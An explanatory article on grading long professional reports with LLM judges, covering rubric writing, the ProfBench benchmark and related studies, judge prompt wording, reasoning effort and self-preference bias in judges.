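# Grading open-ended professional reports with LLM judges: rubric scoring, self-enhancement bias and cost

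## What is being graded, and the three ways a model can grade it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades text, usually written by another language model. Developers use judges to rank models, to test whether a new version is better than the old one, and to train models on work that a simple program can't grade. Much of that work consists of long professional documents, such as investment memos, research plans and consulting reports. Here, *report* means any such document.

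Maths is much easier to mark, because a program can compare the final number with the known one. Programming problems come with unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check what it does. A script can also check some writing instructions, such as using a certain word five times. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) start from these easy cases in *ProfBench* and point out that nobody becomes an expert just by passing exam-style questions. ProfBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) from the chip company NVIDIA. Its tasks are ones a professional might hand to a junior colleague.

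One of its finance tasks comes from a user at a large investment bank that is considering a new unit for health, social and environmental finance. The user wants a memo on IFFIm, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation. IFFIm sells bonds backed by governments' long-term aid pledges, and the proceeds fund the vaccination programmes of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. The memo has to explain how IFFIm reached the capital markets, how it used securitisation (turning future payments into securities that investors can buy today), what risks it faces and whether it has succeeded. It also has to name three to five other organisations or causes that could copy the approach. The user wants mostly prose, with the reasoning laid out, rather than tables and bullets.

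No answer key would work for this memo, because two competent analysts could choose different organisations for the last part and both choose well, or disagree about whether IFFIm has been a success and both argue soundly. A memo can also explain the bonds clearly but cover the risks thinly, and a single grade of "correct" or "incorrect" would not record that difference.

One can list conditions that any good answer must meet. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a restaurant for a Tuesday dinner in New York with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would do, but each must meet three conditions that are easy to check: being in New York, being open on Tuesday night and serving vegan food.

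### The parts of a grading run

A run begins with a task, which is the user's request, and often with source documents that hold the facts the report will need. The *generator*, the model under test, reads them and writes the report. An expert has already written a *rubric* for the task, which is a set of *criteria*, usually weighted by importance. Each criterion is a statement that a report either satisfies or does not. The *judge* reads the report and gives a yes-or-no *verdict* on each criterion. A program then turns the verdicts into a score, which is roughly the weighted share of the criteria that the report satisfies.

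One criterion for the IFFIm memo reads: "States that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile." Another requires the memo to state that vaccines have been among the most successful and best-value health investments anywhere.

A judge needs only a little knowledge of finance to apply either criterion. Suppose the memo warns that IFFIm's credit rating would come under pressure if its cash reserves fell below the required minimum. The judge has to recognise this as the liquidity point in other words, but it does not have to know that the point belongs in a memo on IFFIm, because the expert supplied that knowledge in advance. A criterion may also demand little of the memo. Wang and colleagues class the vaccine criterion as a test of reasoning, though a memo could pass it with one unsupported sentence.

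Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same reports, which they treat as the reference. A *false pass* occurs when the judge answers yes where the expert answered no. A judge shows *leniency* when it gives too many passes, whoever wrote the report.

### Comparing, marking and checking

LLM judges commonly grade reports by giving yes-or-no verdicts, comparing two reports, or giving a single report a number. The judge's task is quite different in each format.

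**Comparing two reports.** The judge reads two reports on the same task and picks the better one. This is easy to set up because nobody has to write a rubric or define a scale, but it leaves the judge to decide what matters. If one IFFIm memo has a full history of past bond issues and the other a sharper account of the risks, two judges may disagree about which counts for more without either having misread anything. A win shows only that one memo was better than the other, and both could be unfit to send to a client. Comparing every pair among *n* generators also takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per task, which is 45 for ten generators. Comparing each generator with one fixed opponent takes only ten.

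OpenAI's GDPval has a fixed opponent of this sort, the work of a human professional. It covers work products from 44 occupations, including slide decks and spreadsheets as well as text. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from each occupation rank unlabeled deliverables, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. The team also trained a model to make the same comparisons faster and more cheaply, but still recommends human experts. An advantage of the format is that it has no ceiling, because a stronger opponent can replace the professionals once models beat them regularly.

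Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, also rely on comparison. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) object in *PRBench* that the scores are coarse, noisy, hard to interpret and not backed by expert judgment. GDPval addresses the last objection by using expert graders, and partly addresses the others by having them write down why they preferred one deliverable. But the graders write these reasons after comparing the deliverables, and researchers have to sort the reasons into categories before they can say what a model did badly.

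The judge can **give a single report a score**, say 7 out of 10. This takes one call per report, and scores for any number of generators can go in the same table. But unless someone defines the difference between a 7 and an 8, the judge has to apply its own standard consistently from one report to the next. The score also doesn't show what the report is missing.

Designers can make scores more consistent by giving the judge written criteria or a reference report of known quality, but then it matters who wrote them. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, scores reports on four axes using a method called RACE. According to Wang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the criteria and the reference report. The same model then scored far above the rest, with more than 48.5 on every axis of what they describe as a 50-point scale. Judges are known to favour reports from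 their own *model family*, meaning models from the same developer and line, and Gemini's role in producing the criteria and reference report is another possible source of bias.

**Answering yes or no on separate criteria.** An expert decides beforehand what a good memo contains and how much each item matters. The judge decides only whether the memo has each item. This is a much smaller task, and a person can check the result. If a judge passes the liquidity criterion, anyone can look for the sentence in the memo that justifies the pass. The failed criteria also show what the generator left out or got wrong.

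A rubric gives no credit for anything the expert who wrote it failed to think of. A memo with an original and persuasive argument against copying IFFIm at all would gain no credit for it unless some criterion happened to allow for it. Using a rubric still seems better for professional reports in most cases, because people can see and repair an omission in a rubric. It is much harder to inspect the basis on which a judge prefers one memo to another without a rubric.

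Most of the well-known benchmarks for professional work have gone this way:

- HealthBench, from OpenAI, grades models' replies in health conversations against yes-or-no criteria.
- PaperBench, also from OpenAI, grades attempts to reproduce machine-learning research papers, again criterion by criterion.
- PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, grades answers to 1,100 finance and law questions against 19,356 yes-or-no criteria, some of which carry negative weights and so take points away.

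The same rubric can be used for many tasks. *FinReportBench* (2026) applies a single list of 35 items to financial reports. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reads the text together with images of up to four pages. With a shared list, experts do not have to write a new rubric for each task, but the list cannot include items specific to one task, such as an item about IFFIm's liquidity policy.

The grading format may even affect which model wins. On the hardest PRBench questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro ranked first in a field that included Claude Opus 4.1, while GDPval's experts ranked Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-5. Much of this difference is probably due to the material, since Patwardhan and colleagues found Claude stronger on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, and GPT-5 stronger on plain text. But someone comparing two whole documents will notice the layout even if nobody asked about it.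 With a rubric, layout carries only the weight given to it by whoever wrote the rubric, and in ProfBench just 3.0% of the criteria concern style.

### ProfBench and its leaderboard

ProfBench has 80 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The 38 people who wrote them live in eight countries and have a doctorate, an MBA or comparable experience in the field. Each task, including its rubric and the grading, took its author about 10 to 20 hours without help from language models. Three models wrote a report on every task: OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1-0528, which the team considered the strongest available for such work in July 2025. Each task's author then marked every criterion yes or no for all three reports, with a short justification each time.

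Each data point pairs one report with one criterion and includes an expert's verdict. There are 7,347 of these pairs. Each criterion is applied to three reports, so there are 2,449 criteria, or about 31 per task. Of these criteria, 62.9% test reasoning and 34.1% test extraction, which means getting the right facts out of the sources.

Some ProfBench tasks are less open-ended than the IFFIm memo. One physics task, on a hypothetical particle called the axion, ends in a single fraction, and a chemistry task on titration requires volumes, concentrations and pH values. A program could mark those final answers. The rubric usefully adds credit for intermediate steps, but ProfBench's overall score mixes tasks that have a right answer with tasks that don't. For readers interested in memos, the finance column is more informative than the total.

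NVIDIA keeps half of the data private so that models cannot learn all the tasks and rubrics from the internet. Its *ProfBench* repository holds the public half, which has 40 tasks and 3,486 pairs.

When ProfBench came out in October 2025, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning effort had the top score, 65.9%. The same model scored 94.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The ProfBench score is an average over criteria, so it means that GPT-5's reports earned about two thirds of the available weight, not that two thirds of the reports were good enough to use. By field, GPT-5 scored 80.0% in consulting, 70.6% in chemistry, 63.7% in finance and 49.3% in physics.

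Newer scores are not directly comparable with that result, because GPT-5 was given the source documents to write from. NVIDIA last ran that version of the test in September 2025, with GPT-5 still first. Outsiders cannot run it because NVIDIA cannot release the documents, as the company explained in December 2025. On the main leaderboard, which NVIDIA last updated on 17 June 2026, generators work from the prompt alone. A third version lets them search the web.

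These differences are large. Wang and colleagues ran o3 under all three conditions:

| What o3 had to work with | All fields | Finance only |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 52.0% | 43.4% |
| Prompt and web search | 56.1% | 55.8% |
| Prompt and source documents | 61.4% | 60.9% |

Without the documents, models often responded to finance and consulting tasks with requests for the missing figures. So a finance score from the prompt-only version depends heavily on what a model has memorized.

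In 2026, NVIDIA reported results with web search for seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download). DeepSeek V4 Pro leads with 59.9, followed by DeepSeek V4 Flash with 57.0. NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3 Ultra and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 tie for third with 56.0. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes ProfBench as a held-out test of whether the model's skills carry over to new kinds of work. If the search tools were similar, which is uncertain, the best open models of mid-2026 score slightly higher than o3 did with search a year earlier.

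The newest proprietary models have been scored on a related test, Scale AI's *PRBench Legal*. Muse Spark 1.3 leads the leaderboard with 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 58.8, whereas the best law score in the original paper by Akyürek and colleagues was 50.

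## Writing criteria that a judge can apply

A data contractor recruited the experts who wrote ProfBench's rubrics. Consultants generally needed two years at one of seven large firms, including McKinsey and Deloitte, or four years elsewhere. Finance authors needed two years at a selective bank such as JPMorgan or Goldman Sachs, and physicists and chemists needed a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities. Candidates also had to pass interviews and a test. Wang and colleagues capped each author at five tasks, which limits how much one person's idea of a good memo can shape a field's rubrics.

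Each author took a task from start to finish, and a reviewer had to approve each stage before the next began. The author first wrote the request and explained where the idea came from, then wrote a rubric of 15 to 59 criteria, each with a written justification, a type and an importance level. The author graded the three models' reports only after the reviewer had approved the rubric, so there was little opportunity to adjust the criteria to suit a report the author liked. Authors rated 23.4% of the criteria critical, 49.8% major, 23.9% minor and 2.9% additional, and these levels become weights in the score.

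Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign of strict reviewing, but it is also a warning against writing a rubric quickly, since even these specialists needed so much correction. In a physics task on an atom with five energy levels, the reviewer complained that several criteria relied on symbols defined only in earlier criteria, and the rubric's writer had to make each criterion complete in itself.

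ProfBench's choice of tasks made its criteria somewhat easier to write. Its requests average about 2,050 characters and usually contain several linked questions, so a good report is less likely to take an approach that the author did not foresee. NVIDIA also asked authors to avoid requests that call for creativity, because even people find originality hard to judge objectively. ProfBench is therefore a better guide to how well a model carries out a detailed brief than to whether it could devise an unusual financial deal.

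One consulting task includes all three types of criterion. In it, a company that runs after-school science classes in English is considering expanding to Hong Kong and wants to know about competitors, hourly profit and room rental.

| Type | Share of all criteria | Example from the Hong Kong task |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 34.1% | Classifies a competitor's teaching as inquiry-based |
| Reasoning | 62.9% | Works out the processing fee as 5% of net tuition plus HK$5 per paid seat |
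| Style | 3.0% | Keeps the third part within 100 words |

More than 70% of the reasoning criteria check whether the logic holds, and about 24% check calculations or claims about causes. Most of the style criteria concern formatting.

### What makes a criterion usable

ProfBench gives its judge the report and one criterion, but not the user's request or the rest of the rubric. Most of the rules for writing criteria follow from that. Authors and reviewers had to check that each criterion had a yes-or-no answer and did not overlap with another, since overlap counts the same point twice. Together, the criteria also had to cover everything important in a good report.

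The contractor keeps its longer list of rules confidential, but *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes a full style guide. Rubricon is a system from Handshake AI that uses a language model to write rubrics, and its guide would suit human authors just as well.

One of the guide's examples of a bad criterion is "States that the P/E is equivalent to 22.2x." P/E is the price-to-earnings ratio, a company's share price divided by its yearly earnings per share. A report on telecoms companies may contain a dozen of these ratios, so the judge cannot tell which one the criterion refers to. The guide's improved version names the company (T-Mobile) and the period (the year to the end of 2024).

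That still leaves rounding unresolved. An analyst who used the share price from a different day might get 22.3, which one judge might pass and another might fail. A finished version could read: "States that T-Mobile's price-to-earnings ratio for 2024 is 22.2 (accept 22.0 to 22.4)."

If the author also wants AT&T's ratio, it should have its own criterion. If one criterion covers both ratios, a report that gets only one right earns no credit. The guide makes an exception for values that are only useful together, such as a latitude and a longitude.

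A ProfBench chemistry criterion shows the problem with bundling several requirements together. It requires a reaction between two named chemicals "in diethyl ether". The report named that solvent once, for all its steps, and described the reaction elsewhere. The judge missed the connection and failed the report on the whole criterion. This was the judge's mistake, but if the solvent had been a separate criterion, the report would have lost credit only for the solvent.

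Tolerances need care too. Another chemistry task asks how much sodium hydroxide to add to a mixture of two acids to reach various points. One criterion gives the pH after the alkali has neutralised both acids as 9.05 ± 0.05, so a report can round to 9.0 or 9.1 and still pass. A second gives the volume needed to reach pH 7 as 0.11938 ± 0.001 litres. But neutralising both acids, a separate part of the task, takes exactly 0.12 litres, which is also within that range, so a report that confused the two points would pass.

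Some flawed criteria get through review. The ProfBench paper gives "Present findings clearly to allow for effective use" as a sample style criterion, and it is hard to say what would fail it. Tkachenko and colleagues checked the rubrics before using them and excluded the entire chemistry field because of vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent numerical precision.

At least one chemistry criterion looks wrong. It requires the report to say that an ylide, a reactive phosphorus compound, forms by an SN2 substitution reaction. In textbook chemistry, the substitution produces a salt, and a strong base then removes a proton from the salt to give the ylide. The judge gave this reasoning and answered no, but the expert had answered yes, so Wang and colleagues list the verdict among the judge's errors.

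### Criteria that penalise a fault

To catch a mistake, a rubric can either award points for "Does not recommend X" or subtract points for "Recommends X", as PRBench does with its negative weights. A yes from the judge raises the report's score under the first wording and lowers it under the second.

A judge can identify a fault correctly and still return the wrong verdict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. In the paper's invented test case, a user says that a clinic's directory sends people to Desk Azure to collect a printed summary, and asks where to go. The bad reply only asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this reply should fail because it asked follow-up questions, but then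 returned "true" for whether it met the criterion, apparently taking "true" to mean that the fault was present. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, made the same error without giving an explanation.

A blank page would also pass any criterion worded as "does not", and such criteria can reward vagueness. Tkachenko and colleagues describe a HealthBench task in which a user's friend has eaten peanuts, has a swollen throat and is struggling to breathe. On physicians' criteria, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply scored 0.338 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scored 0.208. Rubricon's first draft ranked the replies in the same order. Then the system added four criteria, one of which penalised any reply that stated with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude's reply had said it was anaphylaxis, while Gemini's had said it could be, and Gemini's moved ahead.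 Claude's reply returned to first place when Rubricon deleted this criterion and six others that began with "Does not".

Rubricon's guide nevertheless recommends such criteria for specific mistakes that models are likely to make, and its filter is meant to keep necessary safety warnings. The author can often avoid the problem by requiring the correct statement instead. Suppose models tend to write that Gavi itself issues the vaccine bonds. A memo that never mentions the issuer would pass the criterion "Does not state that Gavi issues the bonds." It would fail "States that IFFIm, rather than Gavi, issues the bonds," as would a memo that names Gavi as the issuer.

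Some faults, such as recommending a dangerous treatment, have no correct counterpart. For these, it is probably safest to describe the fault plainly and give it a negative weight. The judge then decides only whether the fault is present, and the program subtracts the points.

### Rubrics written by a model

Since experts need so many hours for each task, developers have a reason to let a language model write the rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues tested how much this changes the results. For each task, they collected answers from eight models, had one judge grade them under both an expert's rubric and a generated one, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

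Rubricon has OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write five draft rubrics and keeps the one that best separates GPT-5.1's own answers from those of a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. It then checks that rubric for gaps, partly by having GPT-5.1 write the worst answer that would still satisfy every criterion. A separate call to GPT-5.1, without the rubric, lists that answer's faults, which become new criteria. Next, Rubricon deletes criteria that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. It repeats the additions and deletions once.

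| Generated rubric | Criteria per task | Correlation with the expert ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One selected draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| All five drafts combined | 103.2 | 0.402 |
| Rubricon after two rounds | 32.3 | 0.428 |

These are averages over four benchmarks. The best rival method reached 0.393. Adding criteria in bulk helped, but a rubric a third as long did better. The deliberately bad answers produced the largest single gain in the first round, and human authors could easily use the same technique.

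The correlation was 0.424 on ProfBench alone, based on only 28 tasks. It was highest on PRBench, at 0.516, where GPT-5.1 also had an expert's step-by-step reasoning.

A correlation of 0.43 is too low for a generated rubric to replace an expert's in choosing the best of several good models. But it probably makes the generated rubrics look worse than they are. Two experts who wrote rubrics separately would not produce identical rankings either, and small errors by the judge can easily reorder eight answers of similar quality. Experts' rubrics also have oddities. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's expert-written answers do not score highly on its expert-written criteria.

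Generated rubrics may already be good enough for training. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 0.739 on physicians' criteria for new health questions when trained with Rubricon's rubrics, against 0.708 with the best competing rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues still advise that experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which saves most of the work of writing them from scratch.

A reviewer can check for criteria copied from a particular answer. Tkachenko and colleagues tried deriving criteria from the differences between models' answers and an expert's reference answer. The resulting criteria made the expert's incidental choices into requirements, and so would have penalised other good answers.

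DeepResearch Bench is open to the same objection because its criteria and reference report come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues argue that this favours Gemini, and add that no expert verified the criteria. Gemini could gain an advantage because, when asked what a report should cover, it will tend to list what it would cover itself, and its own report will then cover those things. The reference report adds to the advantage if the judge compares every other report with Gemini's structure and emphasis.

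Gemini's high scores do not prove the charge, since Gemini was one of the strongest models of its time. On ProfBench's human-written rubrics, it scored 60.3%, slightly below o3. The lack of a lead there gives the charge some support, although the tasks and set-up were different.

Wang and colleagues also treat Gemini's scores on DeepResearch Bench as nearly perfect, which may be a misreading. The scale is built around a reference report, so 50 could mean "as good as the reference". Gemini's score of about 50 would then mean that its work was rated about as good as a reference Gemini had also written. A better test would be to have experts rewrite the criteria and the reference report and see whether Gemini kept its lead.

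### Using agreement between judges to choose criteria

A cheaper alternative to expert review is to give each criterion to several judges and see whether they agree. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, using 104 questions from users of a financial research service and reports from ten commercial products. Language models then drafted 14,450 criteria from those reports, about 139 per question. Drawing on ten products should at least make the criteria less dependent on one model's tendencies than those in DeepResearch Bench.

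Before relying on the LLM judges, the team compared them with three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience. The analysts and the three judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) gave verdicts on 4,052 criterion-report pairs.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split |
|---|---|---|
| Judges unanimous | 2,867 | 569 |
| Judges split | 245 | 371 |

When the judges and the analysts were each unanimous, their verdicts matched 98.67% of the time. This figure excludes the 569 pairs on which only the judges were unanimous. With those pairs included, the analysts unanimously supported about 82% of the judges' unanimous verdicts, which is still good given how often the analysts disagreed among themselves. Disagreement among the judges also helped predict disagreement among the analysts, who split on 60% of the pairs that divided the judges and only 17% of the others.

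Luan and colleagues then kept only the criteria on which the three judges agreed for all ten reports. This left 3,687 criteria, about a quarter of the total. A second filter removed 1,087 that gave every product the same result, nearly always a pass. With the remaining 2,600, the gap between the best and worst products grew from 26 to 36 percentage points, but the ranking stayed the same.

The team uses "gold" to mean that these rubrics give reproducible verdicts and distinguish between products. It doesn't claim to have proved each criterion correct. The analysts checked only whether reports satisfied the criteria, not whether a good report should satisfy them. Requiring unanimity may also remove some of the more valuable criteria. When the team ran the same judge three times, the verdicts changed most often on criteria about insight, so these are probably among the most likely to fail the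 filter.

Han and Kim kept the disputed criteria and tried to repair them. Five judges from three companies graded news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and casual dialogue (USR). Han and Kim split the three datasets' grading instructions into a total of 75 clauses and measured how often the judges disagreed on each. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 most disputed clauses without seeing any human grades, and rewrote 23 others in the same way as a control.

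On the news summaries, agreement between judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. But the judges' agreement with the human experts' ratings did not improve. It changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021) on a scale where 1 means the same order.

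Neither kind of agreement changed detectably on HealthBench, and on the casual dialogue the judges' agreement rose too little to meet the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria affected only 15% of the items. It is also the only one of the three datasets with yes-or-no criteria throughout. The clearest result therefore comes from 1-to-5 ratings of qualities such as coherence, and may not carry over fully to rubrics like ProfBench's.

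Agreement between judges was a good sign in Luan and colleagues' study, which selected criteria on which judges already agreed, but of no use in Han and Kim's, which changed the wording to make them agree. Judges and people usually read a clear criterion in the same way, so agreement on a criterion's original wording is evidence that it is clear. Rewriting an unclear criterion can make judges agree even if they still don't read it as people do.

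Judges will disagree about what "thoroughly" means in a criterion such as "Discusses IFFIm's risks thoroughly". An editing model might change the criterion to "Names at least three risks that IFFIm faces", and the judges would then agree almost every time. But if the expert wanted one or two serious risks explained in depth, the judges would be agreeing on the wrong test. The editing model could not infer what the expert meant, because it was given only the judges' verdicts and explanations.

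*CalibratedRubric*, an earlier study that Han and Kim cite, fits this explanation. It dropped criteria on which judges disagreed instead of rewriting them, and agreement with human grades went up. The drawback is that a disputed criterion may concern something important. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement only to find the unclear clauses, then settling their meaning with a small set of human grades or the original instructions. For a benchmark like ProfBench, someone can ask the person who wrote the criteria about only those that divided the judges.

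## Asking for verdicts and turning them into a score

To get a verdict on one criterion, Wang and colleagues send the judge the whole report, followed by an instruction to evaluate whether the report satisfies a criterion, the criterion itself, and the sentence "Only answer Yes or No." If the judge doesn't reason before answering, it replies with a single token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of one. ProfBench makes a separate call for each criterion and sends the report again each time, so grading one report for each of its 40 public tasks takes 1,162 calls. Combining several criteria in one call would be cheaper.

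Wang and colleagues don't show the judge the user's request, as PaperBench doesn't, because the criteria should make sense without it and because it might confuse the judge. For example, a judge that had read the IFFIm request might grade how well the memo answers it, instead of checking only whether the memo makes the point about liquidity.

The judge also has no access to the source documents or the web, so it cannot check the memo's facts. A memo that invents a bond issue loses no points unless a criterion covers that issue.

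### Wording the question

The answers a judge is allowed to give affect how well it grades. Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the prompt with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge. Yes/No did better than True/False by 2.2 points and better than 1/0 by 4.5 points. Repeating a run with the same prompt changed GPT-4.1's results by no more than 0.2 points, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the gaps.

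They attribute this to yes and no being more common in ordinary language. The ambiguity of "true" may also contribute, since Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently misinterpreted the word when it graded the Desk Azure reply.

Wang and colleagues also tried longer prompts that told the judge it was an expert grader and asked it to analyse the whole answer from every angle and explain its reasoning. These prompts used many more tokens but did not improve the grading.

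Tkachenko and colleagues got a slightly different result with newer judges. Their prompt calls the model an expert judge, explains when to answer YES or NO, and puts the report and the criterion between labelled tags. Like ProfBench's prompt, it leaves out the user's request. They tested both prompts on more than 3,400 of ProfBench's expert-graded pairs. The table gives the judges' agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

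| Judge | ProfBench's prompt | Rubricon's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.582 | 0.580 |

Differences in the prompts and the judges could reconcile the two findings. Rubricon's prompt is only a little longer than ProfBench's and does not ask for any analysis, so its tags may be what helps, because they show the judge exactly where a report of several pages ends and the criterion begins. The judges also differ. Wang and colleagues chose their prompt using GPT-4.1, which had to answer at once, and the best prompt for that model may not be the best for GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers.

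The gains are also small, and two of the four judges hardly changed. But the gains are large enough to change which judge ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with ProfBench's prompt, and GPT-5 mini leads narrowly with Rubricon's. A ranking of judges that uses only one prompt partly measures which models happen to suit that prompt. Anyone setting up a judge should probably test a few short prompts on their own expert verdicts. These results offer little evidence that a long prompt is worth writing.

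Another option is to show the judge some graded examples. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present open-source software for grading with rubrics and test it on students' answers to university chemistry questions. Five graded examples raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 verdicts, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. The software balances passes and fails among the examples to avoid biasing the judge towards passing answers.

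This would be harder with professional reports. The chemistry answers averaged about 120 words, and many students had answered the same question. A benchmark like ProfBench has a different rubric for every task, so examples for a given criterion would have to come from other reports on the same task. Each example would add several pages to the call.

Autorubric also makes the judge explain every verdict in one or two sentences, citing evidence from the text. This shows a person checking the verdicts where to look. But Rao and Callison-Burch warn that models' explanations are rationalisations after the fact, so a sensible explanation does not prove that the judge reached its verdict that way.

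### One call for the whole rubric, or one for each criterion

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of grading written work with a language model. Their study comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Most of the methods produce a number on a scale instead of separate verdicts:

- With a single rubric, the judge reads the question, the response and the full grading scale in one call, and returns a grade.
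- Metaprompting adds a step beforehand, in which a model rewrites the rubric with a persona for the judge, explicit rules and examples.
- With a list of items, the judge gives a yes or no on each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the yeses.
- In criteria decomposition, OpenAI's o4-mini breaks a general rubric down into criteria and subcriteria. An optimiser then chooses the weights that give the smallest error on a set of synthetic examples.
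- DSPy, short for declarative self-improving Python, is software that tries out different prompts, again looking for the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The list of items is closest to what ProfBench does. Dev and colleagues tried it only on the two sets of material it suited, and tried decomposition only on the other two. The four sets were 235 school essays, 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 long answers about biology, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. Human graders had already marked all of them. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's grades were from the human grades on average, as a percentage of the scale.

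| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | not tested | not tested |
| DSPy | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric came first or close to first everywhere. Dev and colleagues report that it reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that is relative to weaker judges using the same method, not to the other four methods. The weaker judge was Prometheus on the harmful requests and GPT-4.1 nano on the DNA orders. Prometheus is an open model trained for grading but built on a much older base model.

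Some of the worst results look more like malfunctions than poor judgment. On the DNA orders, four judges using DSPy's prompt all had an error of exactly 18.8%, presumably because the prompt led them to give the same grades. Dev and colleagues think DSPy fitted its prompts too closely to the synthetic examples, which is plausible. Whatever the cause, the results are a good reason to test an automatically written prompt on real graded work before using it.

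The essay results are a weaker argument against checking criteria separately. The markers gave each essay an overall grade, so o4-mini and the optimiser had to infer which qualities the grade reflected and how much each counted. ProfBench's experts wrote the criteria, set the weights and gave a verdict on each criterion, so neither the criteria nor their weights have to be inferred.

The biology answers are a fairer test, because each question came with an expert's list of up to 22 items. The judge graded each answer against either the whole list at once or one item at a time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list, while the smaller models did better with separate items. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5% with separate items. With only 48 answers, the other differences could easily be chance. None of the five judges was a reasoning model, and all are now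 old, so current judges may well handle longer lists.

If only the total score matters, a strong judge may not need a separate call for each criterion. But a single grade gives reviewers no verdicts on individual points to check.

### Letting the judge reason first

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and some let the user choose how much. Wang and colleagues ran several judges at two levels of reasoning on the same 3,486 pairs. The table shows how reasoning changed each judge's macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the experts that weights yes and no verdicts equally. It compares GPT-5 at its minimal and low settings, and the other judges with reasoning off and on.

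| Judge | Extraction | Reasoning | Style | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.9 | +2.2 | +6.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +1.5 | +1.7 | +6.2 | +2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.8 | +0.9 | +8.1 | +1.1 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 | +1.4 | +14.6 | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +1.9 | −1.2 |

Style criteria gain the most. One requires a report to round all stock prices and equity values to two decimal places, which a judge can't check reliably without going through the figures one by one. An extraction criterion usually requires the judge to find only a single passage. The style figures are rough, though. If the public half has the same mix of criteria as the whole benchmark, they rest on only about 100 pairs.

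Very small models are an exception, because reasoning helps them on every type of criterion. GPT-5 nano's macro-F1 rose from 63.2 to 75.4 when its reasoning effort was raised from minimal to low, with gains of more than 11 points on each type.

Wang and colleagues report that reasoning raised a combined score, macro-F1 minus a measure of bias, by between 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's combined score rose because its bias fell, even though its verdicts agreed with the experts less often. Most of the decline in agreement was in physics, where its macro-F1 dropped from 85.0 to 75.7. Its macro-F1 improved slightly in finance and consulting.

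More reasoning does not always make a judge better. When Wang and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its score rose from 86.0 to 89.5 in physics but fell from 72.1 to 69.7 in finance. GPT-5 also did best in finance at its minimal setting. Higher effort tends to increase bias as well as cost. ProfBench's official judge is therefore gpt-oss-120b with high effort for physics, chemistry and style criteria and low effort for the rest. This mixture scores 78.7 overall, compared with 77.3 for low effort throughout and 78.4 for high. Its true advantage may be a little smaller, because Wang and colleagues chose and scored the mixture on the same pairs.

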